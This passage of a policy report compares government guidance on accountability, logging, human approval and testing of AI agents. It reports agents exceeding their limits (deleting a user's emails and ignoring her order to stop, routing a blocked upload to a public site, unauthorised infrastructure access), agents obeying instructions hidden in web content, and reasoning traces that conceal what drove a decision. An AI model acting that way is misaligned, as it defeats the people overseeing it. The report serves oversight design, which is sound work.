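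The criterion suggests that agencies do this by documenting each agent's actions and decisions, making a person accountable for the combined outcome of several agents, and keeping records that connect accountability to what the agents did. It also suggests they decide who is accountable for data that passes to or from outside systems, such as websites and other organisations' agents. Canada's rules on ownership do not mention outside data. However, AGT.1.1 has no rule for when the accountable person is absent or leaves, and its suggestions are optional, so an agency could arguably comply by naming one person in a document and never updating it.

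IMDA instead divides the duties among four groups within an organisation, and notes that each organisation will have its own structure:

| Group | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Key decision makers** | Board members, executives, department heads | Set the goals, permitted uses and limits on data access; decide how the organisation manages and escalates risks |
| **Product teams** | Product managers, designers, engineers | Design, build, test and monitor the agent; teach people how to use it |
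| **Cybersecurity teams** | Security chiefs, penetration testers | Set minimum safeguards; study likely attacks and test the defences |
| **Users** | Employees who rely on the agent's output | Follow the usage policies, attend training, report faults |

Dividing duties among four groups gives each duty to people with the skills for it, but nobody may be accountable for a bad result even if every group does its part. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, avoids this by appointing a "use case owner" for a system of agents that drafts internal reports. The owner remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system. A technology risk team advises on controls, the development unit builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check and approve the drafts. The development unit also handles changes to the underlying model, since an update could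 alter the drafts in ways that users would not notice.

### What to ask a vendor

Many deployers buy their agents from other companies. IMDA describes a supply chain that begins with the model developer. A platform provider offers the environment in which agents run, a system provider builds the agent, and tooling providers supply the tools it uses. The deployer operates the agent for its users. One company may fill several of these roles.

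IMDA holds the deployer accountable even when it has bought the agent. This makes sense because the deployer chooses the task and grants the permissions, and it usually deals with the people affected. But a deployer can't inspect or repair a model that belongs to another company, so it depends on what the vendor discloses and agrees to. Under IMDA's advice, it should ask:

- what the agent can do, and how the vendor stores and uses data;
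- what the contract says about security, performance and data protection;
- whether each agent can have its own identity and narrowly limited access keys;
- whether the product logs the agent's tool calls and the data it accesses.

If the answers are poor, IMDA suggests finding an alternative, building the agent in-house or giving it a narrower use, such as one that involves no sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer buyers to guidance on the software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

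A deployer can share the financial risk by contract. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends stating which party is the developer and which the deployer, and allocating liability for the agent's actions. The company lawyers in the Legal 500 discussion add audit rights and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), which they consider useful because many insurance policies neither cover nor exclude losses from AI. However, a contract between two companies does not bind the person who was harmed. An indemnity from a chatbot supplier might have reimbursed Air Canada, but the airline would still have had to pay Moffatt.

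By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents in a vendor's software to that vendor's own platform, because the vendor will have tested them there but perhaps not on actions that span several platforms. This restriction should also make it easier to tell whose product failed.

Deployers should be cautious about passing duties to users. IMDA suggests telling users to double-check everything an agent tells them. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, however, the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. A warning may help careful users, but it is a weak substitute for an accurate agent. IMDA's advice to provide a human contact is more useful, because users can then report a fault or challenge a decision.

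### Connecting an action to a person

An owner can answer for an agent only if the organisation can tell which agent acted. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. Typically, the agent holds a secret key, and each system it contacts checks a proof made with that key. If five agents share one account, the log identifies only the account that made a change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that attackers can steal shared or permanent keys and impersonate the agent. The log will then attribute the attacker's actions to the agent.

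IMDA also wants the record to show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user. If an agent changes a customer's address during an overnight clean-up, the record should identify the agent's owner. If a clerk asked for the change, the record should also identify the clerk.

IMDA would tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. This is looser than Canada's requirement for a human owner, because an investigator who traces an action to a supervising agent must still find out who is accountable for that agent. Deployers that use such links should make sure every chain ends with a person.

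A central register lists the agents, their permissions and, ideally, their owners. IMDA recommends one to prevent "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to compare the register regularly with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent not on it. Denying access gives staff a strong reason to register their agents.

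Some agents will still go unnoticed. Most participants in the Legal 500 discussion found it difficult to list their agents, because agents arrive inside vendors' products and enthusiastic employees build their own without review. If an agent uses an employee's login, other systems may not be able to distinguish it from the employee. The register would not block it, and the department might not know to switch it off when the employee leaves.

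The Government of Canada wants departments to log every action an agent takes in a system that the agent cannot change. The simplest way is for the software that runs the tools to write the entries, so that a faulty or hijacked agent cannot omit or rewrite anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents from the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. This would have protected the firewall logs in their patching scenario. Terminal 3, the company with the payroll agent, also logs actions that its system blocked, which can reveal an attempted attack.

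Each time an agent uses a tool, Canadian departments should log the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information passed to the tool. They should record the actual values only when oversight, security or program integrity requires it. This protects privacy, but a payment log that listed only "account number" and "amount" would not show who received how much, so the exception should apply to agents that make payments.

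A log that nobody can alter may still be incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some tools operate outside the system's monitoring, and that the volume of repetitive data makes it hard to find what matters.

McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that governments should hold their own records of what agents do. McMullen, who runs an identity company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, cites a case in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a Services Australia statistics portal in June 2026. The agency learned of it only in September, when OpenAI notified it. Services Australia needed logs that could reveal an outside agent in its systems. A register of its own agents would not have helped, because it had not deployed this one. McMullen also describes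 a "control tower" in the United Arab Emirates that every federal agent must connect to and that logs each agent's actions and reasoning.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Australia and Singapore disagree about how well a model's written reasoning explains its actions. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The Australian Government requires agencies to explain how their agentic systems make decisions (Criterion AGT.1.3). It suggests prompting models to "think step-by-step" and recording the result to capture the agent's "thinking process". Singapore's IMDA warns that this text is not analogous to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

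*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they did so. The main concern in the paper is that written reasoning can be persuasive without being faithful.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, then checking whether the model's answer changes and whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, summarises work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models given the correct answer as a hint often made up a derivation for it without mentioning the hint. In work by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), models corrected errors internally but left them in the written steps. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints, although the hints had influenced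 their answers.

Even a careful reading of an agent's log cannot establish whether the stated reasoning led to the decision. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that a perfectly consistent chain of steps may be either real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation made up to fit the answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes with it. Suppose an agent's record reads "the invoice matches the order, so I will pay it". If a researcher changes the first half to say that the invoice does not match, and the agent still pays, the matching step had no effect on the decision. An auditor who has only the log cannot run this test, and rerunning the agent may not settle the matter either, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

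Some of the evidence is positive. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. But the study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out important factors.

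IMDA still recommends logging an agent's plan and reasoning, because these records can help developers find faults. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, and found it often included personal details the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning suggested it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed it had to include everything it received. The developers could then write more specific instructions and test whether they worked.

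This is a sensible use of recorded reasoning, because a wrong clue does little harm. An error is more serious if an agency uses the same text to explain to a citizen why it refused a grant. The agency should base that explanation on what information the agent received, which tools it used and who approved the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest using recorded reasoning to flag cases where an agent's stated intentions differ from its observed behaviour.

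### Several agents and one wrong payment

In the joint guide's accountability scenario, several agents share a task such as approving payments, and the outcome is wrong. One agent plans the work, another retrieves information and another carries out the transaction. Fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. Suppose each agent performed its task on the information it had, but the retrieval agent found a supplier's old bank details, the planning agent treated them as verified, and the execution agent sent the money to the old account.

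The company needs one owner for the whole payment process. If it had named a separate owner for each agent, each owner could say, with some justification, that their agent had worked as designed. AGT.1.1 suggests making a person accountable for the outcomes of multi-agent systems, and Canada's rule on sub-agents has a similar effect. The owner can contact the supplier and try to recover the money before anyone knows the cause. The company would normally still owe the supplier, whichever agent was at fault.

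The next step is to find out what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log that records all exchanges between agents and what information each agent retrieved. An investigator could start with the payment, identify the agent that made it, and trace the account number back to the outdated file. The log would not show whether the main fault was keeping the old file or failing to verify the account, so the owner should make sure that people make that judgment.

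The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to approve moderate-risk actions. This might have caught the error, but if the approving agents had read the same outdated file, they would probably have accepted the payment too. Their approval would also make the decision harder to trace, without adding anyone who could answer for it.

### Blame without control

A single owner is also a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

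The owner of the payment process could easily end up in this position. They may have had no say in the choice of retrieval tool or the launch date, and no time to read thousands of log entries. Senior managers might also take more risks if they knew a junior employee's name was on the form.

The best reply to this objection is that owners must also get authority and resources. The Government of Canada partly does this by telling departments to train owners and plan how they will staff oversight, but it does not say that an owner may refuse a launch, narrow an agent's permissions or demand more staff. A department can make up for this by choosing an owner who already has these powers. That will more often be the program's manager than the developer who built the agent or the clerk who uses it.

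IMDA's division of duties also offers an agent's owner some protection. Senior decision makers set the permitted uses and the limits on data access, so executives who approve overly broad access should answer for that choice. An escalation path can protect the owner in the same way. If an owner reports in writing that they cannot monitor an agent properly, and a superior keeps it running, the superior should answer for what follows.

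Before naming an owner for the payment process, the company could ask whether that person can insist on a check of new bank details or stop payments if something looks wrong. If not, it should choose someone more senior. The employee it first had in mind could still be responsible for watching the agents and reporting problems.

Even a powerful owner cannot prevent every error, since agents can behave in ways that nobody foresaw. It would be unfair to punish the owner for such an error, but reasonable to expect them to explain it and organise the repair, while the organisation bears the cost. Moffatt received compensation from Air Canada without anyone having to identify an employee at fault.

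## Human checkpoints and the staff they need

The owner of the payment process needed the power to require a person to check new bank details before the agent paid. Such a check is a human checkpoint, a point where the agent must wait for a person to approve, correct or refuse. The guides call this human-in-the-loop. In a looser arrangement, human-on-the-loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters most when an action takes effect at once, because someone watching a payment agent can stop the next payment but not the one it has just made.

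### When a person has to approve

The Government of Canada wants a review step whenever an agent's action changes a system's state, for example by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. The only exception is for actions that are trivially reversible and whose expected impact is "demonstrably low". Adding a tag to an internal document would probably qualify. Closing a client's ticket would not, even though it is easy to reopen, because the client may go without service in the meantime. "Demonstrably" means that a department needs evidence of low impact, such as trial results.

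The guide's own meeting scheduler is a hard case because at level 3 it sends invitations without approval, although sending is on the list of actions that need review. An invitation to three colleagues is easy to cancel and does little harm if it is wrong, but one to a company bidding for a contract might reveal who else will attend, and cancelling it would not undo that. The department would therefore need a rule that depends on the recipient as well as the action.

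Singapore's IMDA asks for fewer approvals, because it considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. It suggests checkpoints for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
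- actions above a limit that the user has set, such as purchases over a certain amount.

The Australian Government requires agencies to maintain oversight but lets them choose between the two arrangements (Criterion AGT.1.2). For irreversible or high-risk actions, the criterion lists "enabling human intervention processes", which could mean approval in advance or only the ability to step in. An agency whose staff only watched could arguably comply while its agent made payments that nobody could recover. It is also unclear whether the listed items are duties or examples, because the criterion omits the words "this may include", which introduce the lists in the neighbouring criteria. The safer reading is that a person should approve anything irreversible in advance.

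The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. As the wrong payment showed, agent approval is most useful when the agents check different sources.

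The guides differ most on moderately important actions. For example, an agent might move expenses between categories in an internal ledger. A Canadian department would need a person to review each change until the department could show that errors had little effect on its budget reports. Under IMDA's advice, the agent could probably proceed unless a change looked unusual. Under the six agencies' joint guide, other agents might approve the changes, and an Australian agency could have an official monitor them. If the agent wanted to delete a client's file permanently, the Canadian, Singaporean and joint guides would all call for a person's approval first.

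### What an approval request should contain

IMDA advises deployers to keep approval requests short and to state the context and risk clearly, without long logs or raw data. The form of the answer should suit the decision. A reviewer can simply approve or reject access to a database, but may need to edit an agent's plan before it starts. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification. Similarly, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, lets users confirm a proposed action or take back control to change its details or add context, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

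A good approval request for a supplier payment might include the supplier's name, the invoice and the amount, with a warning that the supplier's bank account changed last week and that the bank cannot recall the money. The reviewer would then know to phone the supplier. A request that gave only the name of the payment tool would be shorter, but the reviewer couldn't use it to judge the payment.

An approval request should show what an action will do, because the command alone often does not. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of the 290 reports examined involved prompts that showed commands without their effects on files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, proposes, as a hypothesis for further research, that previews of an action's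 effects lead to closer review and better decisions.

If the agent writes the request itself, the description may be as wrong as the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company hides the agent's own prose from the checker so that the prose cannot lead it to a bad decision. Human reviewers need the agent's explanation more than software does, but a deployer can still take the amount and recipient directly from the pending action and label the explanation as the agent's own. The same caution applies to the confidence score that IMDA suggests including, since a high score may make a wrong action look safe.

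IMDA also recommends that the system deny an action by default when no supervisor can be reached, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. This is sensible when a delay matters little, but refusal can also do harm. If an agent detects a break-in at 3 a.m. and asks to lock the compromised account, refusing leaves the attacker with access. A deployer can deal with this by approving a few narrow emergency actions in advance or by keeping a reviewer on call.

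### How Tencent's CodeBuddy asks for permission

CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent developed and uses internally, can plan, write, test and deploy code. IMDA publishes its default permissions as an example of oversight that tries not to exhaust the user:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| **Read files and list folders** | No approval |
| **Edit files** | Approval, which lasts for one session |
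| **Run shell commands** (typed instructions to the operating system) | Approval, which is permanent for that project or command |
| **Make network requests** | Approval |
| **Use outside tools** | Rules that allow, ask or deny, with an extra trust check when a user first connects a tool server |

Users and organisations can loosen these defaults for low-risk projects, such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them for projects with access to passwords, sensitive data or live systems. Dayos also gives its agent more freedom with low-severity tickets. But a Tencent user may be choosing the level for their own project, and has an interest in fewer interruptions.

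Approval of a shell command can be permanent while approval to edit files expires, which is odd because a shell command can edit files and do much more. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring commands in real time. If a user has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the user for approval again.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes to copy a database into a compressed backup file with the day's date in its name. According to the explanation, the original database will not change and the command is "a read-only operation". This is helpful, but it omits that the command creates a second copy of everything in the database, which someone has to protect, and that running it twice on the same day would overwrite the first backup. A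 reviewer who trusted the words "read-only" might miss both problems.

### How many reviewers a checkpoint needs

The Government of Canada tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent needs and how to resource it, including how to manage reviewers' fatigue and keep oversight effective as the use of agents grows. It gives no formula, but the basic calculation is simple. The numbers here are illustrative.

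Suppose an agent takes 3,000 state-changing actions a day and people review 20 per cent of them, at two minutes each. That is 600 reviews, or 20 hours of work, a day. If each reviewer can spend five hours a day on reviews, leaving time for breaks, phone calls and other duties, the department needs four reviewers.

| Actions a day | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Hours of review | Reviewers |
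|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20% | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 9,000 | 20% | 2 | 60 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 20% | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

Tripling the number of reviews triples the number of reviewers needed, although the agent itself may need only more computing power. A checkpoint that works in a pilot can therefore fail when the department expands the service. The cheapest alternative to hiring eight more reviewers is for the existing four to spend 40 seconds on each review instead of two minutes, and this can happen without anyone deciding that it should.

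The 20 per cent assumption is also hard to meet, because under Canada's rule the department would have to show that the other 2,400 actions a day were all low-impact and trivially reversible. If it could show this for only 60 per cent of all actions, it would need eight reviewers instead of four.

Even four people may be too few, because the calculation doesn't account for absences, surges or reviewers becoming less attentive during the day. Each would handle 150 requests a day. If the department capped this at 50 to keep them alert, it would need 12 people for the original volume.

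### Does human approval make an agent safe?

The case for relying on human approval depends on several claims:

1. Every action that could do serious harm reaches a person before it takes effect.
2. The request tells that person what the action will do.
3. The person has the knowledge, time and attention to recognise a harmful action.
4. Having recognised it, the person refuses.
5. The refusal prevents the harm.

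If all five are true, a checkpoint stops serious harm. The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission so often that researchers and developers can measure the answers.

Many agent actions never reach a person because users switch off the approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the habit to excessive and uninformative prompts, and counts 80 reports in which users had approved everything automatically. A checkpoint can also fail if it exists only as an instruction to the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent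 Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and ignored her order to stop.

Even when a request reaches someone, they may not know what they are approving. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee described approving an action expecting one result and getting another. In the survey, 63 per cent said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what the agents claimed.

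The claim about attention is the weakest. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so carelessness may well be more common than they suggest.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in an earlier post. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous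 command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Using both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

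These results should be treated with caution, partly because Anthropic published them to support a change to its own product, which now uses the automated check by default on several plans. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an official who answers for public money. A full-time reviewer also has fewer distractions than someone trying to finish a coding task. Still, a reviewer could catch three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did and miss more than half.

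The illustrative department spends 20 hours a day reviewing 600 actions. If six of those actions were harmful, reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than one of the six on average.

Yan tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds on everyday tasks. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, one relied on a model to review actions, and one set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule allowed the action, required the agent to ask first, or forbade it.

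The people who set their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than those who judged each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and people had personally approved 133 of them. By Yan's counts, the 148 were about 60 per cent of all the overreach the group faced, which implies that roughly 40 per cent went ahead among those who judged each action separately. The group with rules did worse despite seeing about 11 prompts each instead of 18, so cutting the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful.

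Older research on automation bias found a similar weakness in people who were not using AI agents. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, some participants had an automated aid and others monitored the instruments without one. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report, because it had given them a reason to stop looking. This suggests that a reliable agent may be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its reviewers see so few errors.

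A reviewer who recognises a problem may still approve the action if refusing it would cause delays and complaints. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. A manager who measures reviewers by the number of requests they clear gives them the same incentive to approve.

Refusal may not prevent the harm either, because the agent may try another route. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked it. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single action. Anthropic's software returns to manual approval after blocking an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

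### Ben Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, argues more broadly against relying on human approval. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assume people can do this, though most cannot. He also argues that these policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the error, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

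Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

His evidence comes mainly from systems that advise officials, such as risk scores, not from agents that act. Agents strengthen the objection in one way, since they can produce requests far faster than people can read them. But their actions may also be easier to review, because checking whether a payment matches an invoice may be easier than checking whether a prediction about someone's future is correct. Human approval is most defensible where the reviewer has something definite to compare the action with.

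Canada calls for a plan to staff oversight and deal with fatigue, and Singapore advises auditing reviewers. Both steps would address part of Green's criticism, but neither goes as far as his demand for evidence before launch. A department could satisfy Canada's guide with a staffing plan that assumes its reviewers will catch most errors, without testing whether they do.

### Checking the reviewers

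IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping. It also suggests measuring response times and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. If the staffing plan allows two minutes per review and the typical response takes four seconds, reviewers are probably not checking the actions properly.

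Override rates are harder to interpret. If 1 per cent of an agent's actions are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reject 1 per cent, but so might a careless one who rejects requests at random. The department therefore needs to know how many requests contained errors. It could adapt Anthropic's experiment by occasionally inserting a fake request that contains a clear error and has no effect if approved. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when. A reviewer who catches five out of 20 planted errors probably misses most real ones too.

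IMDA also recommends training reviewers to recognise an agent's common failures and making sure they have the expertise to judge its work. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual career paths and be less reliable for candidates with little recorded history. Recruiters keep control of shortlisting and final selection. The training gives them specific problems to look for, but it cannot help much if they have only a few seconds for each candidate.

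Expertise also fades with disuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The Government of Canada advises departments to have experts do an agent's tasks by hand from time to time and compare their results with the agent's. The staffing calculation should include the time both measures take. If each of the four reviewers spent one of their five hours on unassisted work, the department would need a fifth reviewer.

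### Asking less often, and about more important things

The other response to fatigue is to ask people for fewer approvals. During its staged rollout of coding assistants, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) let users opt for sandboxes built into the operating system, in which agents can run some commands without asking for approval each time. IMDA says this reduced the mental load on the people who approve actions, but it publishes no figures on how many requests the sandboxes removed or whether reviewers became more careful with the rest.

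A sandbox is a better safeguard than a tired reviewer because it limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention. It suits work that an agent can do in isolation, such as testing code. It does not help with payments, emails or changes to live records, because these have to take effect outside the sandbox. Anthropic says sandboxes also take a lot of maintenance, since each new capability needs configuration and network access breaks the isolation.

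Deployers can also ask people to judge a plan instead of its individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some of these rejections must reflect a preference for a different approach, not a danger the user spotted, but they show that users are willing to disagree when the question is substantial. A person asked to approve a plan to contact 40 applicants for missing documents can judge whether that is a good idea more easily than a person asked to approve 40 emails one at a time. The department would still need software to stop the agent from deviating from the plan.

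Automated checks can screen actions before they reach a person. Anthropic's check did far better than people in the experiment with testers, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its user's wishes. The sample is too small for a precise error rate. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic does not offer the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. A deployer could use such a check to block obvious dangers and send doubtful cases to a person, who would then see fewer requests, with a larger share worth reading.

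For work with many small, reversible steps, watching the agent may be more effective than approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Human-on-the-loop oversight can therefore be reasonable for such work, provided that staff are actually watching and nothing irreversible can happen before they react.

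These measures affect staffing needs more than faster reviewing does. If the illustrative department could afford only two reviewers, it would do better to narrow the agent's permissions, or move work into a sandbox, until only 300 actions a day needed human review. If it halved the time for each review instead, it would expect the reviewers to miss more. If it could not reduce the number of reviews either way, it should give the agent less work.

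## Testing before, during and after deployment

A department that wants people to review only 20 per cent of an agent's actions has to show that the other 80 per cent are low-impact and easy to reverse. Most of its evidence will come from tests, but these sample the agent's behaviour at one time, and the agent's model, tools and users keep changing. The guides therefore ask deployers to test an agent before release, widen its use in stages, keep checking it in service, reassess it after changes and close it down properly.

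*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, 2026) calls agent testing "nascent". The paper comes from an international network of government testers that includes Singapore, Australia and Canada.

### What to test before release

Take the agent that checks grant applications for completeness and passes unusual cases to an officer. A simple test would give it some complete and some incomplete applications and compare its answers with the right ones. That would miss an agent that gets the right answer after opening the wrong person's file. IMDA therefore recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. The Government of Canada adds realistic edge cases and "worst case" inputs, including hostile ones. For the grant agent, the tests might look like this:

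| What to test | Example |
|---|---|
| **Task execution** | The agent finds every missing document |
| **Compliance with rules** | It sends an unusual case to the officer even when it could guess the answer |
| **Tool use** | It opens only the relevant file, with the right permissions and in the right order |
| **Robustness** | It copes when the document store is offline or a scan is unreadable |
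| **Hostile input** | It does not obey a line in an uploaded letter that tells it to mark the application complete |
| **Several agents together** | When another agent misreads a date, the checking agent catches the mistake |

In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) Statement AGT.6 requires agencies to evaluate their agents continuously. Its first criterion requires tests against unexpected inputs and scenarios. The DTA's summary of the addendum also calls for defined measures of success. For example, an agency could first decide what error rate it will accept, then measure how often the grant agent passes an incomplete application as complete.

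The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest testing an agent at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, because web access, for example, may change what it does. They also mention chaos testing, in which testers break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

A realistic test can cause harm outside the test environment. If the grant agent has a working email account, it may send a letter to an actual applicant during a test. IMDA wants test environments to resemble live ones as closely as possible, but tells deployers to weigh this against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the outside world. A copy of the grants system with a dummy mailbox would be a reasonable compromise.

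An agent may act differently each time it receives the same input, so testers should run each case several times and with small changes in wording. This soon produces more material than people can read. IMDA suggests using fixed rules to check structured steps, such as which tool the agent called, and using models or people to assess its written reasoning. It still wants people to review some of the results.

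### Completing the task and leaking the data

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) shows why testers should score safety separately from task success. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and answering customers. The tests involved no attacks, but the files the agents needed also contained passwords, health information and other sensitive data.

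Each institute built its own test environment and ran each task ten times with each agent. A separate model graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria. The institutes kept the criteria as factual as possible, asking, for example, whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than "sensitive information".

In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to disclose. In the Singapore environment, two of the three agents met every criterion for handling the enquiry correctly, but neither met every safety criterion in any run. A deployer that measured only whether the agents did the job would have missed these safety failures.

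An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak information in it. The institutes therefore excluded safety criteria that were never triggered, and counted them. For one agent on the Korean tasks in the Korean environment, 19 per cent of the safety criteria were never triggered.

Across both environments, the agents met at least 80 per cent of the individual safety criteria. But only 15 to 58 per cent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, task set and environment. A long task offers many chances to make a mistake, so an agent with a high average score can still have a low chance of completing the whole task without one.

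On the tasks Singapore designed, the best agent was fully correct and safe in 58 per cent of runs in Singapore's environment and 35 per cent in Korea's, although the agent and the grading model were the same. A department should therefore be wary of a vendor's test score, because the score may change considerably once the agent runs on the department's own systems.

### The Google and Singapore government sandbox

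In August 2025, Google and three Singapore agencies began a roughly four-month trial of computer-use agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance.

For the website checks, the testers planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses, and the agent found them. Planting faults is a good method because the testers know the right answers in advance.

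In the chatbot tests, the agent had to enter prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards, then record the replies. According to Fintech News Singapore, it entered the prompts with close to full accuracy in different languages and formats. IMDA reports that the agent had trouble reproducing longer replies because it read them from screenshots. This is a serious weakness in an agent that tests other software, since the department might approve or reject a chatbot based on something the chatbot never wrote. Early on, the agent's own content filters also blocked some of the test prompts as harmful.

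In the social assistance trial, the agent often put unneeded personal details on the form, though IMDA gives no percentage. The testers had deliberately supplied those details. Fintech News Singapore adds that the agent occasionally asked a person to confirm first. An applicant who badly needs the money will probably agree to share almost anything, so the deployer could protect applicants more reliably by withholding details the form doesn't require than by asking them to confirm.

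The testers also hid instructions in web content, such as advertisements. In some cases the agent obeyed these instructions and visited other websites, which a list of permitted sites could have prevented.

In the social assistance trial, the agent could guide people through a complicated application, but it also overshared. Baek and colleagues found the same combination in office tasks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore presents the trial as a success because of the agent's guidance, but the Agency's advice to combine controlled tests with gradual deployment fits these results better than its upbeat account does.

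### Seven accounts and four kinds of data

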